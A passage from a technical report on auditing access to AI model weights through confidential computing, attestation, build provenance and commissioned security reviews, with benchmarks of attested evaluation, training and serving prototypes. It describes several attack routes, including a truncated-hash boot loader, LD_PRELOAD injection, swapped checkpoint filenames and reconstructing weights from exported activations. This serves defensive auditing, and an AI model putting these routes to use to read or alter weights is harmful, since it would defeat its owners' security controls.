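1. A reviewer reads a fixed version of the source code, with its dependencies and settings, and lists every way it could output or alter the weights.
2. A build system turns that version into an image, and nobody adds or substitutes anything on the way.
3. The auditor obtains the image, or at least a trustworthy hash of it.
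4. The auditor calculates the measurement that the image should produce, which becomes the reference value.
5. The server returns an attestation report with the same measurement.

The hardware helps only with the last step. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit a service that summarises WhatsApp messages in confidential VMs. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes how an insider could break the chain during the build.

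In their scenario, a developer replaces the VM's boot loader with a version that checks only the first 4 of the 32 bytes in a startup file's hash against the expected value. The developer includes the change in a legitimate update, so colleagues approve the new measurement. The developer then searches for a malicious startup file whose hash begins with the right 4 bytes. This takes about 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts on average, or about 72 minutes at a million attempts per second, whereas matching all 32 bytes would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The malicious file gives the developer root access, and the VM still reports the approved measurement.

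### Connecting a binary to its source

An auditor can check the build in three ways, each of which requires trust in different people.

Two builds of the same source usually differ, because the tools record the time or the folder name, or process files in a varying order. If the developer removes these differences and fixes the version of every tool, anyone can repeat the build and get an identical binary. This is called a reproducible build. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the developer's build machines or the people who run them, but still has to trust the compiler and the other tools, since a compromised compiler would insert the same backdoor into everyone's copy.

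**Signed build records.** A build service fetches a given version of the source, builds it in a clean environment and signs a record listing the source version, the dependencies, the build instructions and the hash of the result. The auditor has to trust whoever runs the build service and whoever can use its signing key. If both are the developer's employees, the record is good evidence that an ordinary engineer didn't tamper with the build, but weak evidence that the build service's administrators didn't.

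The auditor also needs to know which signing keys to accept. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), NCC Group's review of a Google AI service, found that Google's written procedure for tracing binaries to their source didn't explain how to validate these keys. Someone following it would have accepted a signature made with an attacker's key.

**Binary comparison.** The auditor compares the official binary with one built from the reviewed source, or compares a new release with the last one reviewed, and tries to explain every difference. This is useful when a build is almost reproducible. The auditor has to trust the analyst's skill and tools. In the boot loader scenario, the dangerous difference might be a single number in a very large image.

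Meta's service used none of these methods fully when Trail of Bits reviewed it. Meta has since set up automatic builds with verified build records, and it keeps lists of the versions and hashes of its open-source dependencies. Hess and colleagues conclude that these measures help assure Meta of what its images contain. But the images are not yet fully reproducible, so outsiders can't get the same assurance by reading the source. The reviewers also recommended that two people from independent teams approve each published measurement, with one taking responsibility for the code change and the other confirming that the measurement came from a logged, automatic build of that change.

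### Public logs of releases

A developer could give the auditor a clean image and run a special build on one server. If the developer also controls the list of approved measurements, the auditor may never learn that the special build exists.

A public log of releases makes this easier to detect. The developer enters each image's measurement in an append-only log before using the image, and the key broker releases the key only to images with proof of an entry. The special build therefore has to be in the log, where the auditor will find a measurement that matches no known release. The broker will still release the key to that build, so the log is useful only if someone checks it regularly and asks for the image behind every entry.

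The WhatsApp app on the user's phone enforces the rule by refusing to connect to a server unless Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed a proof that the server's measurement is in the log. Hess and colleagues found that the app didn't check which log the proof came from, so a Meta engineer could have entered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log. The proofs also never expired, so the app would have kept accepting servers running an old image with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems, and proofs for VM images now expire after three weeks.

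The scheme still depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Meta left this finding unresolved and replied that an attacker would need two separate organisations to cooperate. Hess and colleagues also want Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a measurement and publishing the image, because researchers can't examine a release from its hash alone.

### NCC Group's reviews of AWS

Cloud providers rarely let customers inspect the code beneath their VMs, so an auditor who wants to rule out access by the provider's staff may have to rely on a review that the provider commissioned. NCC Group's review of the AWS Nitro System is an early example. AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022, the review ran into the first quarter of 2023, and NCC Group published the results that May with a short notice, Redford's *Public Report* (2023).

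Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, assessed seven claims about the servers that host customers' VMs:

- AWS employees have no way to log in to these servers.
- No administrative interface can access customer content on them.
- Employees cannot access content on the servers' own storage or on encrypted volumes.
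- Employees cannot access encrypted data in transit on the network.
- Every use of an administrative interface requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every such use.
- The servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. They interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, watched screen shares, and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did not examine the implementation in detail or test anything. The review also excluded the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro cards (AWS's own control hardware) and their software, and physical security. The hypervisor produces the attestation documents for Nitro Enclaves, so an auditor can't cite this review as evidence that those documents are reliable.

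In 2025 AWS hired NCC Group again, this time to review Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across many machines. In EKS, AWS runs the machines that assign the customer's programs to separate worker machines. A model's weights would normally be on the workers, but anyone who controlled Kubernetes could start a program there to copy them.

Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, confirmed all eight of AWS's claims after a six-week project. Several repeat the Nitro claims about logins, content, authentication, logging and tested software. The others concern matters specific to EKS:

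- More than one person must review and approve changes to the administrative interfaces.
- AWS staff cannot read the backups of the Kubernetes database or the unencrypted keys that protect it.
- Customers who turn on audit logs can see everything AWS staff do through their cluster's interface.

Again, the reviewers relied on interviews and documents and did no hands-on testing. They confirmed that the administrative interfaces cannot access customer content on the worker machines, because AWS restricts its staff to an approved list of commands. But they didn't review the commands on the list or the code that enforces it. They also left out automated accounts and the people who hold those accounts' credentials. AWS's definition of customer content doesn't include access controls or permissions, so the review doesn't show whether AWS staff could change a customer's key-release policy.

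AWS's posts about the reviews omit most of these limits. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* and AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* list the claims and quote NCC Group's favourable conclusions, but neither mentions that NCC Group did no testing or that it could not confirm that the implementation matched the design. The reviews are reasonable evidence that AWS designed both systems to exclude its own staff. They don't cover the customer's employees, who are usually the bigger concern in an audit of a developer.

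### Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's AI service

Trail of Bits had much more access to Meta's system. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing it in February 2025, using the source code, the documentation and the deployed machines. They tested how the VMs behaved when started with modified hypervisors and altered startup files. In April and May, they spent another five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes.

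A request to the service first passes through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs to hide the user's IP address. It then reaches a confidential VM called the orchestrator, which sends it to a second VM that runs the language model. A third VM checks the response. All three use AMD SEV-SNP, and the last two also use NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The phone checks the orchestrator's attestation report, and the orchestrator checks the other two VMs' reports.

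The reviewers reported 28 findings:

| Status after the fix review | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | Informational | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Two of the findings concern inputs that the launch measurement didn't cover. The VM read a file of environment variables after launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a Meta insider could have set the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into each program it starts. The insider's code would have run inside the VM under a valid measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, all from a short list of harmless characters.

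The VM also accepted unmeasured ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied a table with a fake device that read and wrote the VM's protected memory. Meta replaced the boot loader with one that checks the table against an expected hash, and Meta included that hash in the launch measurement.

Other findings concerned the attestation checks. The reports had no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one VM and stole its connection keys could have impersonated the service indefinitely. The app also accepted the firmware version in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, and the model's VM didn't verify its GPU's report. Meta fixed all three problems. An auditor shouldn't assume that a developer's own verifier performs even basic attestation steps like these.

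The audit was about users' messages, but two of its low-severity findings would matter in an audit of who can change the model weights. Its threat model is less reassuring for weights than for messages, because it lists read and write access to models among the powers of Meta's engineers and contractors.

Meta logs a hash for each set of private files, such as weights and prompts. To compute it, Meta hashes each file's contents and then hashes the results in order of filename. The filenames themselves are not part of the hash. For two files with contents A and B, the result is

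H( H(A) ‖ H(B) ),

whatever the files are called. An engineer could therefore rename the files, as long as their order stayed the same, and the server might load a different file as the model. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which a file that reviewers had ignored becomes the model checkpoint. If the set contained an old checkpoint, the same method could put it back into service. They recommended hashing a package that preserves the filenames.

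Meta left this unresolved, arguing that the private files can't run code and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack less feasible. The report's executive summary incorrectly lists the problem as resolved, while the detailed finding and the results of the fix review both list it as unresolved.

The other low-severity finding was that the server checked whether the private files were in the log but started even if the check failed. Meta fixed this, and a test confirmed the fix. Trail of Bits believes that Meta would have found many of the problems if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

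NCC Group (2025) separately audited the same service for Meta, mainly by reading source code. The audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, and produced 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

### NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute uses Google's own AI chips to process requests from phones. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing it in 2025 and reported 11 findings: three medium-risk, four low-risk and four informational. Google hired them, and their review did not cover the underlying SEV-SNP platform.

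Anderson and colleagues examined some routes that the reviews of AWS and WhatsApp covered only lightly. They read the rules that restrict administrative commands and checked more than 370 services that the system's programs may contact. They called the second check light-touch because they knew little about many of the services.

The reviewers also looked at crash dumps, the copies of a program's memory that an operating system may save when the program fails. These are important in an audit of weights because a dump from a serving program could contain part of the model. Google had disabled full dumps and, over a screen share, crashed each of the three main programs to show that none produced a full dump. The reviewers could still see the programs' error messages in the crash tool, and had to rely on Google's assurance that these never contain private data.

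The reviewers concluded that Google had strong protection against individual malicious insiders, but that "Google, as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data. A central Google system authorises the servers, and Google could make it authorise a modified server. A developer that builds the software and controls the key release has similar power over its own weights. An auditor may be able to establish that no small group of employees can copy the weights, but this would not show that the company as a whole is unable to do so.

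### Comparing types of review

The five access questions need different kinds of review. In a penetration test, reviewers attack a running system, and in a continuous audit, they keep checking it as it changes.

| | Design review | Source review | Penetration test | Continuous audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | The routes that the design allows | Export functions and leaks in the reviewed code | Any route the testers manage to use | New logins, exports and images as they appear |
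| Who can change the weights? | Whether the design includes a check on loading | Whether the code performs the check correctly | Whether an altered file loads | Whether each loaded hash belongs to an approved checkpoint |
| Who can replace the software? | The planned approvals | Flaws in the build and signature checks | Whether an unapproved image runs | Each release and its approvers |
| Who can change the key-release policy? | The planned roles | Flaws in the broker, but not who holds each role | Whether one person can make an edit alone | Each edit and role change |
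| Who can touch the hardware? | The planned site controls | No answer | An answer only if the test includes the site | Entry records and inspections |
| When does the answer become outdated? | When the design or actual practice changes | When the code changes | When the code, settings or known attacks change | Between one check and the next |

A design review can be quick if the question is narrow. In 2024 Google hired NCC Group for ten person-days to analyse whether the key to an encrypted disk could leave secure hardware unencrypted (Visinescu, 2024, *Public Report*). A developer could commission a similar review of the key that protects its weights.

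A penetration test can prove that a route exists, but failing to find one may mean only that the testers ran out of time. Results also go out of date as the system changes. In 2022, NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space, a service for running attested software in the cloud. It received source code and container images and found no vulnerabilities in the components in scope (Gazdag, 2022, *Public Report*). According to NCC Group's *Public Report* on its 2025 assessment, which mostly tested the live system, Google had by then added Intel TDX, as well as an independent attestation verifier and AWS's system for managing identities. The 2022 review could not have covered these additions.

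Attestation can keep a review from going out of date so quickly. If the source code reviewers record the measurement of the image they examined, an auditor can check years later whether a server still runs that image. If it does, the review still applies to that server until someone discovers a new flaw or attack. Nobody outside AWS can make this check for the Nitro review, because it covered a design rather than an identifiable version, and a Nitro attestation document doesn't give the hypervisor's version.

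Software that changes often needs something closer to a continuous audit. Trail of Bits' main review took four weeks, and a developer who releases a new image every week would release four more during a review that long. An evaluator embedded in the company can instead compare each release with the last one reviewed and read only the changes. This is much faster, but a small change can make old code dangerous, so the evaluator should repeat the full review from time to time.

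### Reviewing secret code

A common objection is that outsiders can't review the inference code of leading models because developers keep it secret. Competitors would otherwise copy the optimisations that make a model cheaper to run. Without the source, the public can't repeat the build, so reproducibility seems to offer outsiders little.

A common proposal is to have named auditors review the code under a confidentiality agreement. Meta already shares private files, including model weights, with contracted reviewers in this way. At the time of NCC Group's review, outside auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify the binaries, so Google decided who could check them. Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

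Confidential review works better with a public log. The auditor reads the source, rebuilds the image and signs a public statement giving the image's measurement and the review's conclusions. Anyone who can get a fresh attestation report from a server can then check that the server runs the reviewed image, without seeing any code. Hess and colleagues recommend a version of this when Meta has to delay publishing an image, for example while it fixes a vulnerability. A contracted reviewer would examine the changes and publicly attest to the results.

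The public still has to trust the auditor, and in every review described here, the company being reviewed hired the auditor. Trail of Bits notes that its report became public at Meta's request. A developer can make such a review more credible by agreeing in advance that the auditor may publish what the review excluded and which findings remain unresolved, and by letting someone else choose a second auditor.

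Developers can also reduce the amount of secret code. Meta rebuilt its model-serving VM around vLLM, an open-source inference program. Another developer might publish everything except its optimised GPU code. But if the secret code runs in the same VM as the weights, it can probably read them. The auditor must then review that code too, or confirm that the published code around it blocks every way it could send the weights out.

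## Prototypes and deployed systems for attested training and serving

Researchers and companies have built attestation systems for evaluating, training and serving models. Measurements from these systems help an auditor assess two objections a developer may raise, that attestation slows models down too much and that nobody has made it work at the scale of a leading model. Most of these systems aim to prove which model ran or how it was trained, so they provide better evidence about who could change the weights than about who could read them.

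### Running a benchmark inside an enclave

Developers are reluctant to give their weights to an outside evaluator, and evaluators are reluctant to share their test questions with a developer who could train the model to pass them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send this material to a TEE, which releases only the score.

1. **Prepare the model.** A TEE starts from a public image and puts a new public key in its attestation report, as in a key release. The developer checks the report and sends the full model, encrypted for this TEE alone. The TEE quantises the model to save memory, returns the smaller version in encrypted form, and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the two versions. A developer can skip this step if the full model fits in the TEE.
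2. **Run the audit.** A fresh TEE receives the encrypted model from the developer, and the encrypted test code and test data from the evaluator. It runs the test code in a sandbox, so that neither the code nor the model can tamper with earlier measurements. The code outputs one overall result, and the TEE publishes a record that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
3. **Serve the audited model.** A third TEE downloads these records and includes them in its own attestation report. It loads the model only if the hash matches. Each answer to a user comes with an attestation that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result.

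The single result in step 2 limits how much dishonest test code could leak, which is important because the developer can't read that code. A score to one decimal place has about 1,000 possible values, or 10 bits. The model in the prototype has 8 billion weights of 4 bits each, so the code would need at least 3.2 billion runs to leak them all through the score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in AWS Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves have no GPU, so the model ran on CPUs. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarisation and toxic requests.

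| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%. The price more than doubled because AWS customers have to rent a larger machine to leave four cores for the enclave. Most of the cost comes from not using a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU, and cost 48 times as much in the enclave. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with CPU cores outside an enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times.

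The record from step 1 proves that the small model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model, partly because of a smaller context size. If a developer audits the small model but deploys the full one, the public has to accept the small model as an approximation of the full one.

If Nitro works as Amazon claims, neither the evaluator nor the administrators of the rented machine can read the weights. The developer uploads the model from its own copy, so its employees have the same access as before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the parties could repeat an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This would make the score more credible but the weights less safe, because a flaw in any one platform would expose them.

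### Interpretability tools on a large model

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to study a model's internals as well as its answers, because benchmark scores may miss hidden abilities. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since designed a way to do this inside a TEE. Evaluators could record and alter activations (the intermediate values a model computes), calculate gradients, and see which parts of the network handle a given input. The design would limit and monitor what they export.

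Pour Demain tested this on a platform from Tinfoil, the company behind Modelwrap. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to Tinfoil's account, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Confidential mode added 6.7% to the time for ordinary serving and 33.4% with vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute.

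The difference comes from how the CPU sends instructions to the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. The serving program, vLLM, normally records them once and then replays them with a single instruction per token, a technique NVIDIA calls CUDA Graphs. But vllm-lens uses hooks, small pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and replaying a recording doesn't run Python. The library therefore turns recording off, and the CPU has to send each operation separately.

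Confidential mode hardly affects calculations on the GPU, but encrypting its traffic with the CPU adds a small delay to each exchange. Each token requires only a few exchanges when the recording is on, but hundreds when it is off.

McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two effects with timings in seconds, which appear to come from a different model:

| Set-up | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Added by confidential mode |
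|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 s (11%) |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 s (33%) |
| Recording off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 s (38%) |

Nearly all of the extra delay comes from switching off the recording, not from the hooks themselves. The difference between the first and last rows also matters for an evaluator's budget. With hooks and confidential mode, the work took 4.9 times as long as ordinary serving, mainly because running without the recording is slow on any machine. Tinfoil thinks a redesigned library could switch off the recording only for the layers under study.

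The test shows that these tools can run on a very large model in confidential mode. It had no secret to protect, though, because GLM's developer, Z.ai, publishes its models' weights. With a secret model, the hooks would need close review. A hook runs in the same program as the model, so a malicious one could copy the weights directly. Even honest activations can reveal them. Part of each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output y:

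y = Wx.

If the layer is d values wide, an evaluator who exports x and y for d suitable inputs can collect them in two square matrices, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

W = YX⁻¹.

This takes 2d² exported numbers for d² weights. A strict limit on export volume therefore protects most of the model, while an evaluator with unlimited exports could reconstruct it layer by layer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal with a similar design, also routes all exports through a controlled channel that limits how much of the model anyone could extract.

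In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations of a proprietary model, in which the model's owner and the evaluator use a GPU enclave to keep their secrets from each other. As in *Attestable Audits*, the enclave keeps the weights from the evaluator but doesn't restrict the owner's staff. OpenMined supplied the software, and its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports the pilot as the first such evaluation. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

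### Attesting each step of training

Systems that produce evidence about training are newer. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, developed with the startup Mithril Security. AICert used a TPM to measure a machine's software and to link the code and data for a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights. It worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only for fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. A TPM doesn't encrypt memory, so AICert would not have stopped the machine's administrators from reading the weights.

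The most complete later system uses confidential VMs and GPUs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, attest individual operations, such as preparing a dataset, training, fine-tuning, evaluating a model or answering a prompt. Each operation follows the same steps:

1. The host starts a TDX confidential VM, and Intel's TDX Module measures its image.
2. Someone requests an operation and sends a challenge, which works like a nonce. The request includes the inputs or says where to find them, and the host saves them to disk.
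3. The VM reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them.
4. The VM carries out the operation, with the help of an attested GPU, and hashes the output.
5. The VM ties the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes to its attestation report, which Intel's quoting enclave signs.
6. A verifier checks the signature, the challenge, the VM's image and the evidence from the GPU. It then compares the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

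For a training run, the hashes cover the training data, the model's architecture, the training settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into units) and the finished weights. An auditor can link reports by matching their hashes. If the weights produced by training, tested in the evaluation and loaded by the serving machine all have the same hash, nobody swapped the model in between.

The training data is often too large for the VM's memory, so the VM leaves it on an unprotected disk and reads records in random order as it needs them. As with weights on a disk, a single check beforehand would miss later changes. But if the VM hashed the records in the order it read them, each run would produce a different hash because the order varies.

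Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, which doesn't depend on the order. The VM hashes each record dᵢ together with its position i in the dataset, treats the result as a number, and multiplies all these numbers modulo a large prime q:

MSH = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q.

Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. The product of the hashes is 105 in any order, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by q. If an administrator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. Each hash also covers the record's position, so the administrator can't return the third record when the VM requests the second. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime for q.

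The prototype used one H100 GPU. The table shows some of its timings, measured with the data on disk or, where there was no large dataset, with the model alone.

| Operation | Without the new measurements | With them | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics on a dataset of books | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 from scratch | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
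| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Answering 50 prompts in a chat | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Answering one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

These increases are larger than the paper's because the paper divides the extra time by the total time rather than the original time. Both columns include the overhead of TDX and the GPU's confidential mode, so the table shows only the overhead added by the extra evidence.

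Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the VM does with it next. That adds little to the 311 milliseconds that fine-tuning spends on a record, but a lot to the 4 milliseconds that simple statistics take. The single prompt is slow because the system hashes the whole model first. A server could hash its model once, keep it in protected memory, and answer many prompts without hashing it again.

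The system is designed to prove where a model came from, not to keep it secret. Because the host saves the inputs to disk, its administrators could read a starting model that arrives unencrypted. The developer also receives the finished weights, and the report doesn't record where they go next. To learn who can read the weights, an auditor would have to review the VM's checkpoint-saving code and find out who holds the keys to the checkpoint storage.

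### Checking a sample of the training run

The alternative is to train on ordinary machines and use a TEE only to check the work afterwards. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system called AFTUNE for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model that they aren't allowed to see. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the starting model. The customer supplies the training data and settings.
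2. The provider trains the model on its usual GPUs. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive training steps. At the edges of each block it saves the values that enter and leave, and it sends the customer their hashes.
3. When training is over, the customer picks some blocks to check.
4. A TEE at the provider loads the saved values for those blocks and compares them with the hashes. It then repeats the calculation and checks that it gets nearly the same output.
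5. The TEE tells the customer whether each block passed, without revealing any weights.

Small blocks are enough because the output of one is the input of the next. A provider can't change a result in the middle of the run without breaking the calculation in at least one block. The customer has to keep the choice of blocks secret until the provider has sent all the hashes, or the provider could cheat in the blocks that won't be checked.

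The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how much of the run it changed. If it tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a share π of all blocks, the chance of detection is approximately

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

A customer who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of finding an altered one if the provider altered 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it altered one. Skipping training steps is therefore easy to detect, because it affects many blocks, while a targeted edit to the weights is harder to detect. In one calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, a customer who checked half of all blocks had only a 50% chance of noticing that the provider had altered 10% of the parameters.

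The TEE's processor and the GPU round numbers differently, so the check has to allow small discrepancies. Jin and colleagues found this margin safe for training, because harmful edits to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors. For serving in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some malicious changes were as small as the rounding errors and could have passed the check. They recommend at least 32-bit precision for checks on serving, which would be a serious expense for a provider that serves models with 8-bit weights.

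AFTUNE increased fine-tuning time by 11% to 28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger blocks made training faster but the checks slower. By comparison, when the researchers trained a small image model entirely inside a TEE without a GPU, training took about 31 times as long as normal. AFTUNE also needed at least 179 GB of storage to fine-tune Qwen3-14B on 2,048 samples. At that rate, a million samples would need about 87 TB.

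AFTUNE gives good evidence of how the weights changed but no evidence of who saw them, and it may even make access to them harder to audit. The model trains on unprotected machines, where administrators can copy it from memory. The saved values also include complete checkpoints, each of which is another copy of the weights that the provider has to protect.

### The distance to frontier pre-training

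Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its data. Of the models in these experiments, only GPT-2 went through it, and it has 124 million weights. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For GPT-2 on about 586 million tokens, this gives

6 × 124 million × 586 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

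The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, over 20 million times as many. Training a leading model takes at least 10²⁵ operations.

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, but a leading developer trains across thousands of GPUs whose connections also need protection, so more time on the same machine would not close the gap. They point out that each machine could hash its own share of the data and that anyone could multiply the results together. But they leave attestation of such a run to future work, including how to handle a compromised machine. AFTUNE avoids the memory limit by checking one block at a time, but its tests cover only fine-tuning, and its largest language model has 14 billion parameters.

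An auditor can reasonably ask for this kind of evidence on a fine-tuning run that fits on one attested server. Nobody has published a working example for a frontier pre-training run, so an auditor of such a run will have to rely mainly on signed checkpoints, access logs and reviews of the training code.

### The cost of confidential serving

Serving is much further along. NVIDIA says, based on its own tests, that models on its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal performance in confidential mode. The company ran Qwen3.5-397B with 8-bit weights on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. It varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256, and every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

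| Prompt length | Smallest loss of throughput | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

The average over all 14 tests is about 96% of normal performance, so "up to 98%" describes the better results. In the worst case, a developer would need about eight extra servers for every hundred. Confidential mode reduces performance more when the GPU receives its work in small pieces, which is also why the interpretability hooks were slow on the H200s. NVIDIA relied on recent changes to the serving software that reduce this slowdown, so a developer with older software might lose more performance.

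The benchmark measures a server that is already running, so it leaves out the time to start the VM, check the attestation reports and load the weights. Programs that move a lot of data between the processor and the GPU would slow down more. Still, the figures agree fairly well with the 6.7% from the Pour Demain test, which used older GPUs and a different model. Researchers can make their own measurements with *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for serving models in commercially available TEEs. Its designers tested it with Llama-3 8B and measured the overhead of their software separately from that of the hardware.

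A developer of a large model can therefore no longer reject confidential serving for speed alone. It may have other reasons, such as losing the remote logins it uses to fix faults, having to build a secure key broker, or owning a lot of older hardware.

### What AI providers offer

Few of the largest providers give their customers attested access to a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 methods for governing AI systems in use, one of which is to run a model in a TEE that outsiders can verify. He finds that the cloud companies have the technology but don't extend it to their main model services:

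- Google sells confidential VMs and an attestation service. Vertex AI, through which customers use Gemini and other models, doesn't offer attested inference.
- AWS sells Nitro Enclaves. Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, doesn't offer attested inference either.
- Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any confidential inference for their models.

Ansari classes the method as "near-term", meaning two to three years from use, and attributes the delay to providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. His findings are based on documents he saved on 22 May 2026, so they don't cover anything a provider launched later. They also cover only what customers can buy. A developer could run its models in TEEs without telling customers, and an auditor with the right terms of access could ask for the attestation reports directly.

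Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because he expected it to overlap with OpenAI's own, which may have excluded an important exception. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TDX confidential VM, with a public policy that lists the approved models, software and system prompts. Cohere may be another exception. It trains its own models, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains how customers can verify a TEE before they trust it. The primer alone doesn't establish which of Cohere's models run in a TEE that customers can verify.

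Attested serving is more common in two other settings. WhatsApp's AI service and Google's Private AI Compute use it to protect people's messages and requests, as reviews by Trail of Bits and NCC Group describe. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Phala sell attested access to openly published models. These services show that attested serving works in production, but they mainly aim to protect users' data, and those serving openly published models have no reason to restrict access to the weights.

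In 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference without claiming that Claude, Anthropic's model, runs this way. An auditor reviewing Anthropic could use the design as a checklist, but would need attestation reports from the company's servers to show that Anthropic follows it.

### The systems compared

The table leaves out the double-blind pilot and AICert. "Owner" means the party that supplied the model. None of these systems control the owner's own copies.

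| System | Hardware | Model | What the test measured | Who could still read the weights | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro Enclave with 4 processor cores | Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights | Benchmark scores, speed and price | The owner; Amazon, if Nitro doesn't work as claimed | A signed link between the weights, the test and the score | 2.2 times the price without an enclave; 48 times the price on a GPU |
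| Pour Demain's test, as told by McCann-Sayles and Verma | Eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Delay with and without interpretability hooks | Anyone, because the weights are public; with a secret model, the owner and possibly an evaluator with unlimited exports | Interpretability tools work on a very large model | 6.7% more time for ordinary serving; 33.4% with hooks |
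| PAL*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel TDX and one H100 GPU | GPT-2 for training; models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for fine-tuning | Time to hash and attest each operation | The owner; host administrators, if the inputs arrive unencrypted | A signed link between the data, the settings and the finished weights | 6% more time for training and 1.4% for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, on top of the cost of the TEE |
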